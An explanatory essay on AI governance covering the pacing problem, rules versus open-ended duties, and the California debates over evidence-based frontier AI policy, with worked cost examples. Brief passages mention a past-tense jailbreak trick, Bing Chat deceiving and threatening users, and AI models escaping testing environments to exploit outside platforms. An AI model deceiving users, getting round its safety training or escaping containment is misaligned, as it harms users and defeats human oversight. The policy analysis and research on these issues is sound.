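# Adaptive AI governance and fixed rules: what evidence-gathering institutions can and cannot do

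## Why governing a fast-changing technology is difficult

AI governance covers the laws, public bodies and company practices that determine how people may build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of the current debate is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write, program, answer questions and work through longer tasks in almost any field. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Governments find it difficult to write rules for these models because the technology changes while they are still finding out what it does. Regulators of cars and nuclear reactors faced the same difficulty.

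### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws meant to govern it. The phrase is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, edited with Allenby and Herkert. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant described technologies that were accelerating while legislatures were deadlocked, regulation had become rigid and courts moved slowly. As a result, he argued, some problems remain under rules that no longer fit them, and others have no meaningful oversight.

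A law can stop fitting a technology as it changes, or lawmakers may not pass one at all. Andrew Askland, in his introduction to Marchant and colleagues' volume, observed that privacy rules often capture "a snapshot of a technology", which then moves away from the concepts in the rules. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (2021), Marchant recalled discussions fifteen years earlier in which some people insisted that only binding law would do for nanotechnology. By 2021 the United States still had no binding law specific to it.

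The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed. But a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

Regulators often wait on purpose, because a rule written too early may stifle a useful product or waste effort on one that fails, as Margan explains in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*. Waiting was tolerable when a technology took decades to spread, but it is less so for AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Some companies build their strategy on this delay. Margan describes "regulatory entrepreneurs", with Uber under Travis Kalanick as the model case, which grow quickly where the law is unclear or hostile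 and then mobilize their customers to lobby for changing it.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms are coming and still be able to change the technology. These conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say how it should change. Later the effects are plain, but businesses, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

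Technology Liberation Front, a technology-policy blog, treats the Collingridge dilemma as more or less another name for the pacing problem. The two overlap, but a faster legislature would solve only the pacing problem, because legislators would still not know which law to pass in a technology's early years.

Societies have controlled the harms of some technologies, which the dilemma, taken literally, implies is impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds a good deal of success. Air pollution was manageable because even an unfamiliar engine emits gases whose chemistry is well understood. The risks of nuclear power and civil aviation were much harder to calculate but easier to control. Reactors are few, technically competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in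 several layers of protection so that one fault does not become a disaster. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the only large-scale failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, is projected to cause no deaths.

The same article lists three kinds of cases that go badly: newly identified causes of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". General-purpose AI closely fits the last description and probably fits the other two, so the aviation record is less reassuring for AI than it first appears.

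Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the remedies. These included keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can later correct, and favouring many small units of production over a few very large ones. AI has so far developed in the other direction. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it, and repairs after deployment disrupt many users at once.

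### What kind of rule?

The kind of duty a government imposes affects how severe the pacing problem is.

A fixed rule, such as a speed limit, is a legal duty whose content is set before anyone acts. An open-ended duty, such as the duty to take "reasonable care", gets its content afterwards, when a court or regulator decides case by case whether someone met it. Lawyers call an open-ended duty a standard, which causes confusion in AI policy, where the word more often means a technical standard, an agreed specification for how to build, test or manage something. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that fixed rules typically cost more to write, while open-ended duties typically cost more to interpret and apply.

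The usual AI example of a fixed rule is a compute threshold, which places legal duties on any model whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act sets such a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The rule's great merit is that a developer can tell beforehand whether a planned model will exceed the threshold. Its weakness is that training compute is a proxy for how capable, and therefore how dangerous, the model is. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, ask what happens if better algorithms deliver the same abilities with far less computation. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers already get large gains by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which a threshold on training compute does not count.

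Negligence law is an open-ended counterpart to fixed rules. A person harmed by an AI system can sue the developer, and a court then decides whether the developer acted reasonably by the standards of the time. This duty contains no fixed number that could become outdated. But the developer learns exactly what the duty required only after the harm, and may not learn it even then. Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across the firm that trained the model, the firm that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it and the person who used it.

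Both forms so far are binding law, or hard law. Soft law consists of measures that no court enforces directly, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private technical standards. Marchant favours soft law for AI because governments and industries can adopt it quickly and drop whatever fails. However, he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI, and he wrote for the Carnegie Council that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered on their promises. Voluntary codes can still be enforced indirectly. Leading journals refuse stem-cell papers from researchers who cannot show that they followed the agreed research standards, and courts may hold a company liable for ignoring principles that its industry has come to accept. Marchant concedes that AI companies have less reason to comply when a guideline would reduce their profits.

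Frontier AI governance is still mostly voluntary. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 that describe how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to require such practices by law.

Rules can also be divided into process rules and substantive rules. A process rule requires a developer to document, test or report something, but does not limit what it may build or sell. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, consists mostly of process rules, which require developers to share certain information about risks. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do with a system. An example would be a ban on releasing any model that gives novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon.

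How strict a rule is does not depend on whether it is legally binding. SB 53 is binding, but its requirements are mostly procedural. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is voluntary, but the version summarised by Bengio and colleagues contains a severe substantive limit. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger, the company is to halt further development until its safeguards meet a specified standard. However, OpenAI wrote this limit itself and can change it.

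### What developers know and policymakers do not

Writing any kind of rule for AI requires knowledge of the technology, and developers know more about their models than policymakers do. This information gap exists mainly because developers hold the evidence. They have the models themselves, including internal versions more capable than anything on sale, the results of their own tests, and training records that show what data went in and what safety problems came up. Once a product is released, they also have logs of how people use it. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders' limited access to such data holds back independent study of how chatbots affect their users.

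Outsiders cannot easily rebuild this knowledge. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so hardly any university could repeat the work to check a developer's account. Reuel and Undheim observe that the people who understand the newest systems mostly work for companies with interests of their own, and that an outside expert's knowledge can be out of date within months. Collingridge's idea that nobody can foresee a technology's effects at an early stage therefore needs qualifying for AI. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* notes in passing that the consequences may be unknown, or known only to those closely involved in the development.

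Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private, since disclosure can reveal trade secrets or help attackers. But secrecy can also hide practices a company would rather not defend, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed data, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive is behind it.

Even developers cannot always predict what a new model will do. They often cannot explain why it produced a given output, and they cannot offer the kind of numerical safety guarantee that is normal in mature safety-critical industries. Policymakers therefore lack some facts that companies already have, which disclosure laws can bring out, and others that nobody has yet, which only research and testing can produce.

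Three methods of testing come up constantly in this debate:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare models. The tasks may be hard multiple-choice questions, programming problems or office work in a simulated company.
- A capability evaluation asks whether a model can do some particular thing, often a dangerous one, such as helping to carry out a cyberattack. It may use a benchmark, but it may also use a longer exercise built for the purpose.
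- Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or behave harmfully. Red-teamers adjust their attacks to the system in front of them. One known trick is to put a forbidden request into the past tense, which can be enough to get round a model's safety training. If a red team finds nothing, that does not mean the risk is low, since the team may have lacked time or access.

Developers run all of these on their own models. A testing institute is a public body that evaluates models for the government, so that officials do not have to rely entirely on what a company reports about its own product. The main examples are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

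### The evidence dilemma

Slow lawmaking, late knowledge and private information together create what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. The 2026 edition of their report does not recommend one error over the other.

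There is usually some evidence of AI's harms. Cases of fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual imagery made with AI are well documented, but nobody has systematic figures on how common or severe they are. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public bodies should not dismiss a harm because the data are incomplete, or claim more certainty than they have. On this view, press coverage is a poor measure of harm but a usable early warning.

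Governments can also try to make the evidence arrive sooner. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to do so through measures that include safety evaluations, disclosure requirements, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, asks policymakers for more such measures, in particular reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence. These measures can shorten the wait for evidence, but lawmakers still have to decide what the law should require in the meantime.

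Proposals for governing AI fall into three main groups. Advocates of adaptive governance want institutions to gather evidence first, by testing models and collecting disclosures, and to revise the rules as results come in. Advocates of binding rules want legal limits set in advance because they do not think the public should bear the risk while evidence accumulates. Advocates of restraint consider oversight more harmful than the risks it addresses, and want governments to intervene only when a specific harm justifies it.

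## The case for gathering evidence first

"Evidence-based AI policy" became a slogan in the autumn of 2024, during an argument over a Californian bill, SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to safeguard against catastrophic harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen them. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

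In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill targeted models by their training cost, which he thought was a poor guide to their danger. A small specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, and a law that ignored it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted any Californian law to rest on "empirical evidence and science" and to keep pace with the technology. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but did not say how much evidence would be enough.

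Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, rejected the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. In a California State Senate press release, he objected that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, since nobody can enforce voluntary commitments. A commentator in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, noted that the bill required companies to write safety commitments and keep them but let the companies decide what those commitments said, which makes it less strict than the veto message implies. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, called the bill's approach "trust but verify" and urged lawmakers to preserve it in future bills.

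### From the veto to the California Report

Five days before the veto, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a short statement on how to settle such disputes. They took a position between people who wanted strong regulation against extreme risks and people who wanted none. They argued that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy". They also asked for research on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. They wanted to end up with a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific new capability, to policy responses.

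Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was one of the seventeen. When Newsom announced the veto, he said he would work with her and others on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Li was hardly a neutral choice, since she had publicly opposed SB 1047 and her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Her co-leads were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

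In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in its final form on 17 June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular bill, but they did set out what should count as evidence. Because the science of testing AI is too immature to insist on randomised trials, as medicine often can, they also accepted historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing. They pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. If they are right, lawmakers cannot dismiss a type of harm merely because it has not happened yet, which was the crudest argument against SB 1047.

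They also recorded how much the evidence had changed in the nine months since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test in their own field. In May 2025 Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This evidence emerged without an attack. But much of it came from the companies' own reports, so the state still relied on developers to tell it how dangerous their products were.

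This is why the Californian group adopted "trust but verify" as its motto. Developers understand their models best, so policymakers should use their expertise and have outsiders check it. In practice this means public disclosure of safety practices and pre-release tests, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a government system for reporting harmful incidents, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Bommasani and colleagues advised the state to begin with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have made useful reports hard to find among irrelevant ones. They conceded that even mandatory systems miss many cases, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. That autumn California enacted SB 53, a transparency law. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented it as a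 blueprint for measures that generate evidence.

### What the advocates ask of policymakers

All seventeen people who wrote the 2024 statement returned to the subject in July 2025, joined by Chayes, Cuéllar and Scott Singer, a lead writer of the California Report. The 2024 statement had treated evidence mainly as a condition that a law must meet, and had asked for a high standard of proof before "highly committal" policy. In 2025 they dropped that request and argued that governments facing the evidence dilemma should also use policy to produce evidence faster.

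They want governments to encourage developers to test a model before its release and to bring in trusted outside bodies, such as the public testing institutes. They add that a test result means little to anyone who does not know the test conditions, so developers and testers should publish whether the developer paid the testers, whether the testers were free to disclose unfavourable findings, how much time and access they had, and how the result affected the decision to release.

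Testing before release cannot show what happens once millions of people use a model. The group therefore wants the law to require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices to both officials and the public, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm. It also wants governments to monitor harms after release, but no precise standards exist for who must report an AI incident, what counts as one, or whom to inform. The group suggests borrowing from cybersecurity, where a 2022 American law already provides for a federal database of incidents.

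To find out how easily someone could misuse a model, outside researchers often have to jailbreak it, which means getting round the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Developers' standard terms of service forbid this, so even honest researchers risk a ban or a lawsuit. The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, which would legally protect researchers who follow agreed rules and responsibly report the flaws they find.

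The programme also asks governments to strengthen defences outside the AI industry. A model's help is usually just one of the steps needed to cause harm. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a pathogen still has to obtain the materials, so a government can tighten controls on suppliers. It can also make ordinary software harder to attack. These measures seem the safest part of the programme because they reduce an existing danger even if AI adds little to it.

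Finally, under the programme, governments would help scientists reach consensus, perhaps through a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Researchers do not yet agree on what would count as credible evidence that a model helps people build biological weapons. Without that agreement, a new test result may restart the old argument. The programme gives much more detail on how to obtain evidence than on what a government must do with it. It mentions protocols that tie particular findings to particular responses, but leaves them largely to future work.

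### Biased evidence and the case for process rules

The sharpest criticism of this movement came from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* in response to the veto and the 2024 statement. They agree that good policy needs evidence and want better evidence themselves. But they argue that the evidence now available is skewed, and that a government that waits for more of it will systematically neglect some risks.

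Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft launched its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes deceived or threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them, so other developers could not learn from the episode.

Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile remarks about a social group, and easily check that the training worked. Subtler prejudices in the model's associations remain after this training and are harder to detect. Unprecedented harms are even harder to detect, because a system can have a good record right up to the disaster. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes were one reason engineers neglected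 the safety warnings.

Who does the research also matters. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite research which found that a large majority of the academic computer scientists studied had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. This gives reason to suspect that researchers as a whole look harder for some results than for others, though it does not show that any particular finding is wrong.

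Their solution is to treat process rules, such as duties to report, differently from substantive rules, such as bans. They argue that ignorance about a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules, because the less a government knows, the more it gains from a duty to document and report.

A crude proxy such as a compute threshold is easier to defend in a process rule, such as a registration requirement, than in a ban on release. If the threshold catches a harmless model by mistake, a ban deprives the public of a useful product, while a registration requirement only makes the developer file unnecessary paperwork.

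Casper and colleagues list fifteen objectives for governments, which fall into four groups:

- A public institute would research risks, evaluate models and collect the best methods of managing risk.
- Nine duties would put information on record. Developers would register frontier models, even those they use only internally, and describe their basic features and intended uses. They would assess the risks themselves and have an independent party do so too. They would also report on their plans for reducing risk, their monitoring after release, their security, their computing resources and their procedures for shutting a model down.
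- Two measures would expose these records to scrutiny. Regulators would see them in full and the public in redacted form, and courts could compare a developer's records with those of its competitors.
- Three measures would bring individual problems to light: labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and prompt reports of serious incidents.

Without a duty to keep records, companies have a reason not to write things down. An engineer's email about a design flaw can help a plaintiff in court, and lawyers commonly advise firms to be careful what they write. If every developer has to document its risks, none gains by staying silent, and a careless developer has to worry that its records will look worse than a rival's. This comparison is also meant to address an obvious weakness in the list, which is that nothing in it directly stops a developer from completing every form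 and then releasing a dangerous model. Much of the deterrence would come from public scrutiny and the courts, but in February 2025 none of the seven jurisdictions surveyed provided for the comparison in court. The European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen measures. The United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted only one, a public institute.

They answer the objection that this would burden developers too much by arguing that documentation costs far less than a restriction on products, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. That is a good answer for the largest companies, but a weaker one for small developers that have made no such commitments.

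Another worry is overreach, since information gathered under process rules could lead to lawsuits and stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues accept that this may happen, but argue that it would be because the information had persuaded people. They find it odd to argue that a democratic society needs protection from knowledge about the products it uses. Their reply supports the legitimacy of the later rules, though it will not reassure a company that expects to lose from them.

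### Where the two camps part

By mid-2025 the two groups disagreed less than their rhetoric suggests. Both want outside evaluation, more disclosure and incident reporting, and neither thinks governments should do nothing while they wait for evidence. The July 2025 paper even cites Casper and colleagues when it warns that "evidence-based policy" has sometimes served bad ends.

They differ more on whether risk assessments should be mandatory. Casper and colleagues would let the law require assessments by independent parties, whereas the July 2025 paper asks governments to "incentivize" evaluation before release. That paper also makes marginal risk central, but Casper and colleagues note that any forecast of future marginal risk will be partly speculative. A government that insists on settling that forecast before acting can therefore always find a reason to wait.

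Both sides cite the history of tobacco. Casper and colleagues use it to attack the demand for more proof. They set recent remarks about AI regulation beside the testimony of a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". But they warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as one group.

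In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues instead read the same history as a failure of disclosure, to be remedied by making companies reveal what they know and having others verify it. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they emphasised doubt. The first compulsory warning, in 1966, said only that cigarettes "may be hazardous". The report denies that AI companies necessarily share the tobacco companies' motives. Some people who commented on the draft still thought the comparison unfair, because AI developers publish safety reports voluntarily.

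Tobacco seems a better argument for disclosure than for acting without proof, because the companies had the evidence and hid it. With the most extreme AI risks, even the developers may not have the evidence. Fossil fuels, which the California Report also covers, are a closer parallel. Oil company scientists forecast damage that was still decades away, and ExxonMobil researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. Policymakers who accepted only observed harm as evidence would have had to ignore those forecasts, even if the company had published them.

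The two groups have also clashed over the disclosure of company ties. Casper and colleagues complained that the 2024 statement did not disclose ties between five of its seventeen authors and for-profit companies. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. In July 2025 the statement's authors printed a list of their company positions.

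Readers needed to know about these authors' financial ties, particularly because the 2024 statement called for a high standard of proof while a bill on the subject was awaiting the governor's decision. A shareholding does not make an author's argument false, and much of what these authors now recommend would place new duties on AI companies. Outside testing does not remove the problem of financial ties, because independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, as the Californian legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has pointed out (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

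### What a test is worth

Both camps assume that evidence is worth the effort and delay of gathering it. An invented example shows when this is true. Suppose a new model has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody restrains it, it will cause a loss of 100 units. A rule would prevent all of that harm, but it would also take away the model's benefits, a loss of 30 units. The government wants to minimize the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

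| Situation | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No test, rule imposed | 30 | 30 |
| No test, no rule | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
| Perfect test | 0.2 × 30 | 6 |
| Test with errors | (0.05 × 100) + (0.15 × 30) + (0.08 × 30) | 11.9 |
| Test with errors, and a fifth of the harm during testing | 11.9 + (0.15 × 20) | 14.9 |

Without a test, the government should do nothing, because the rule costs 30 for certain and the expected harm is only 20. This is the reasoning behind the demand for evidence before committing to a policy. It is correct on these numbers, although one model in five still does its full damage.

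A perfect test lets the government impose the rule only on dangerous models. It then bears the rule's cost of 30 one time in five, so the expected cost falls from 20 to 6. The saving of 14 is the most that any test could be worth here. The test does not itself make any model safer, so it is worth paying for only if the result could change what the government does.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose this one misses a quarter of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for a tenth of safe ones. The probability that a model is dangerous and passes the test is 0.05, which adds 5 to the expected cost. The test catches a dangerous model with probability 0.15, adding 4.5, and leads to restrictions on a safe one with probability 0.08, adding 2.4. The total is 11.9. Misses are less common than false alarms but add more to the total, because each one costs 100 instead of 30. The test is still well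 worth having. After an alarm, the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 20% to about 65%, which easily justifies the rule.

Testing also takes time. If a fifth of the harm occurs during the test, the government loses 20 on each dangerous model it catches. (Missed models do their full 100 of harm either way.) This raises the expected loss by 3, to 14.9. The test now saves 5.1 compared with doing nothing, so it is not worth running if it costs more than that. If more than 54% of the harm occurred during testing, even a free test would not be worth running, because too little harm would remain to be prevented after an alarm.

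Whether to wait also depends on the initial probability that the model is dangerous. If that probability were one half, the expected loss would be 32.75 from waiting for the same slow, imperfect test and 30 from imposing the rule at once. The two losses are equal at a probability of about 0.45. So two people can agree on how good a test is but disagree about whether to wait for it, because they started with different estimates of the danger.

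Casper and colleagues' criticisms apply to the numbers themselves. If companies withhold bad results, or testers look only for what is easy to measure, the true miss rate may be far higher than the official one. With a 50% miss rate and the same delay, the expected cost is 17.4, and testing loses about half of its remaining benefit.

### Whether institutions can learn

In the example, the government acts as soon as the alarm sounds. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich doubt that institutions behave this way. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review in February 2026, they call for humility because nobody yet knows AI's long-term effects. They recall that early railway authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers.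 AI regulators today could be making the same kind of mistake.

They do not conclude that governments should wait, since inaction is also a decision that shapes society. They argue that the choice between a bad law now and no law until later seems so stark only because people assume legislatures get one attempt. If a legislature can correct its mistakes, each mistake does less harm. They therefore want regulators to keep gathering evidence and adjusting their rules, and to review how well they are learning from that evidence.

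However, they admit that this is difficult because agreement on a rule is often hard to reach and governing institutions tend to favour stability over revision. Rules therefore usually persist even when the evidence suggests that they should change. This is a serious problem for the evidence-first case because, in the worked example, a finding that leads to no new rule prevents no harm, and one that leads to a rule two years later prevents only the harm that has not yet occurred.

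California offers an early case. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI assessors and auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. On 18 November he went much further, releasing recommendations for state baseline safety standards, independent testing throughout development, and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Alondra Nelson, who wrote the 2024 statement with sixteen others, was among the expert advisers.

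Advocates of gathering evidence first can fairly count this as a success, since the governor who vetoed SB 1047 for lack of evidence changed his position as evidence came in. But the recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, so some of the evidence came from harm that had already happened. The vetoed bill would already have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The new proposals still have to pass the legislature, and Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports them, noted in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that legislators would not return until 7 December.

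## The case for binding rules settled in advance

Advocates of binding rules doubt that governments will reliably act on the evidence their institutions gather, especially when acting would cost a powerful company money. They want the law to state a company's duties before any harm occurs. A regulator who finds a breach then has to enforce the law but does not have to argue for a new one.

### Certainty, equal treatment and bargaining

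Companies can plan better when they know their duties in advance. A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model wants to know what the law will require before the model can be sold. Under an open-ended duty, its lawyers can only estimate what a court will later consider reasonable. Cautious firms may then hold back harmless products, while bolder firms release risky ones.

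Flexible regulation can burden businesses too. The British government originally chose to regulate AI without a dedicated regulator or statute because it wanted flexibility. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* asked at the time whether this would leave businesses uncertain and let some issues fall between regulators. By February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, at least 13 British regulators had some responsibility for AI and none specialised in it.

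Binding rules also treat competitors alike. Suppose two developers would each spend an extra month on safety tests if the other did the same. If the tests are voluntary, a developer that runs them alone loses a month of sales to its rival, so both may skip them even though both would prefer that both test. A legal duty to test solves this if the penalty for skipping the tests exceeds the profit from releasing early. But it works only on companies within the law's reach, and most developers of the leading models are American or Chinese.

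Fixed rules are also harder to bargain away in private. If a regulator can adjust a duty, a company has reason to exaggerate the cost of compliance, and the regulator often cannot check. The company can also build its product first and then argue that changing it would be ruinous. To change a statute, the company has to persuade legislators, who usually act in public and by recorded vote. Legislators can give way too, and the European Union has already revised its AI Act, but opponents have a chance to contest the change. This protection is weaker while the law is still in draft, when a company can lobby to keep a strict limit out.

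### What voluntary promises leave open

The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called this work invaluable, but said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the institute disagree about safety. The last gap seems the most serious, because a developer can cooperate fully with a test, reject its conclusion and still release the model.

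Developers told a House of Commons select committee that they would not release unsafe models. However, companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The same promise can therefore mean different things at different companies. Former employees also described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

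Voluntary arrangements can still be useful. The institute built its expertise under them, and companies might share less if lawyers decided exactly what the law required them to hand over. But a company is most likely to abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which may be when the public most needs that promise kept.

### Who decides which risks are acceptable

A testing institute can estimate how likely a model is to help someone carry out a cyberattack, but it cannot determine how much of that risk the public should accept in return for better medicines or cheaper software. In the worked example in the previous section, the harm counted as 100 units and the lost benefits as 30. Better tests would have improved the estimate of the danger, but someone would still have had to choose those two values.

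Advocates of binding rules argue that this choice belongs to elected representatives, because the people who bear the risk can vote them out. Under the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's proposal, the institute would supply technical evidence, ministers accountable to Parliament would set the limits, and a separate regulator would enforce them. The regulator could pause dangerous training, prohibit a release or suspend a service.

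This arrangement gives the limits a democratic basis without requiring members of Parliament to become experts in machine learning. But it leaves the decision to ministers rather than directly to Parliament, so the limits are quicker to change and easier to negotiate in private. The committee accepts some of this tradeoff, since it also says regulation must become more flexible.

### When a fixed rule is worth writing

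Kaplow offers a way to decide between fixed rules and open-ended duties. Under either, somebody has to work out what good conduct requires. Lawmakers do this once for a fixed rule, before anyone acts. Under an open-ended duty, each company does some of the work when it takes legal advice, and a court does more after a dispute. A fixed rule therefore takes more work to write but less to apply.

A rule recovers the extra cost of writing it when *n* × *s* is greater than *W*, where *W* is that extra cost, *s* is the saving each time the rule applies, and *n* is the number of times it applies before it becomes outdated. Kaplow's main conclusion is that fixed rules are most attractive when the same conduct recurs often. If the conduct is rare and varied, lawmakers may do expensive research into situations that never arise.

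Two examples with invented figures illustrate this for different kinds of AI. In the first, five developers each release four frontier models a year. In the second, 20,000 firms use hiring software, and each checks its legal position once a year.

| | Frontier releases | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of writing the rule | £10 million | £10 million |
| Applications a year | 20 | 20,000 |
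| Saving per application | £50,000 | £1,000 |
| Total saving a year | £1 million | £20 million |
| Time to recover the cost | 10 years | 6 months |

A fixed rule is clearly worthwhile for hiring. For frontier models, it would take ten years to recover its cost, and changes in the technology would probably make it obsolete long before then. On these figures, an open-ended duty suits frontier developers better, even though a fixed rule would save fifty times as much per application for them as it does in hiring.

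Once a court has decided what an open-ended duty requires, other companies can rely on the decision almost as if it were a fixed rule. But someone has to sue first, and a market with five developers may produce very few cases.

However, these figures cover only the cost of running the law, not any difference in how well the two kinds of duty prevent harm, which could easily matter more for frontier models. If a fixed rule reduced the chance of a £100 billion disaster by one in 10,000, it would prevent £10 million of expected loss, enough to cover its whole cost. An open-ended duty deters a company through the prospect of paying damages, which is a weaker threat to a developer that could not afford to pay for a disaster of that size. But the fixed rule's benefit depends on lawmakers knowing which rule would reduce the risk. If they choose the wrong one, they will have spent the £10 million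 and may have made the public less careful.

A government could also decide what each frontier developer must do before each release, because there are so few of them. It could handle twenty individual approvals a year, but probably not 20,000. Approval would settle the developer's duty before any harm occurred, and no single rule would have to fit every model. But it would also bring back the private negotiation that fixed rules are supposed to prevent.

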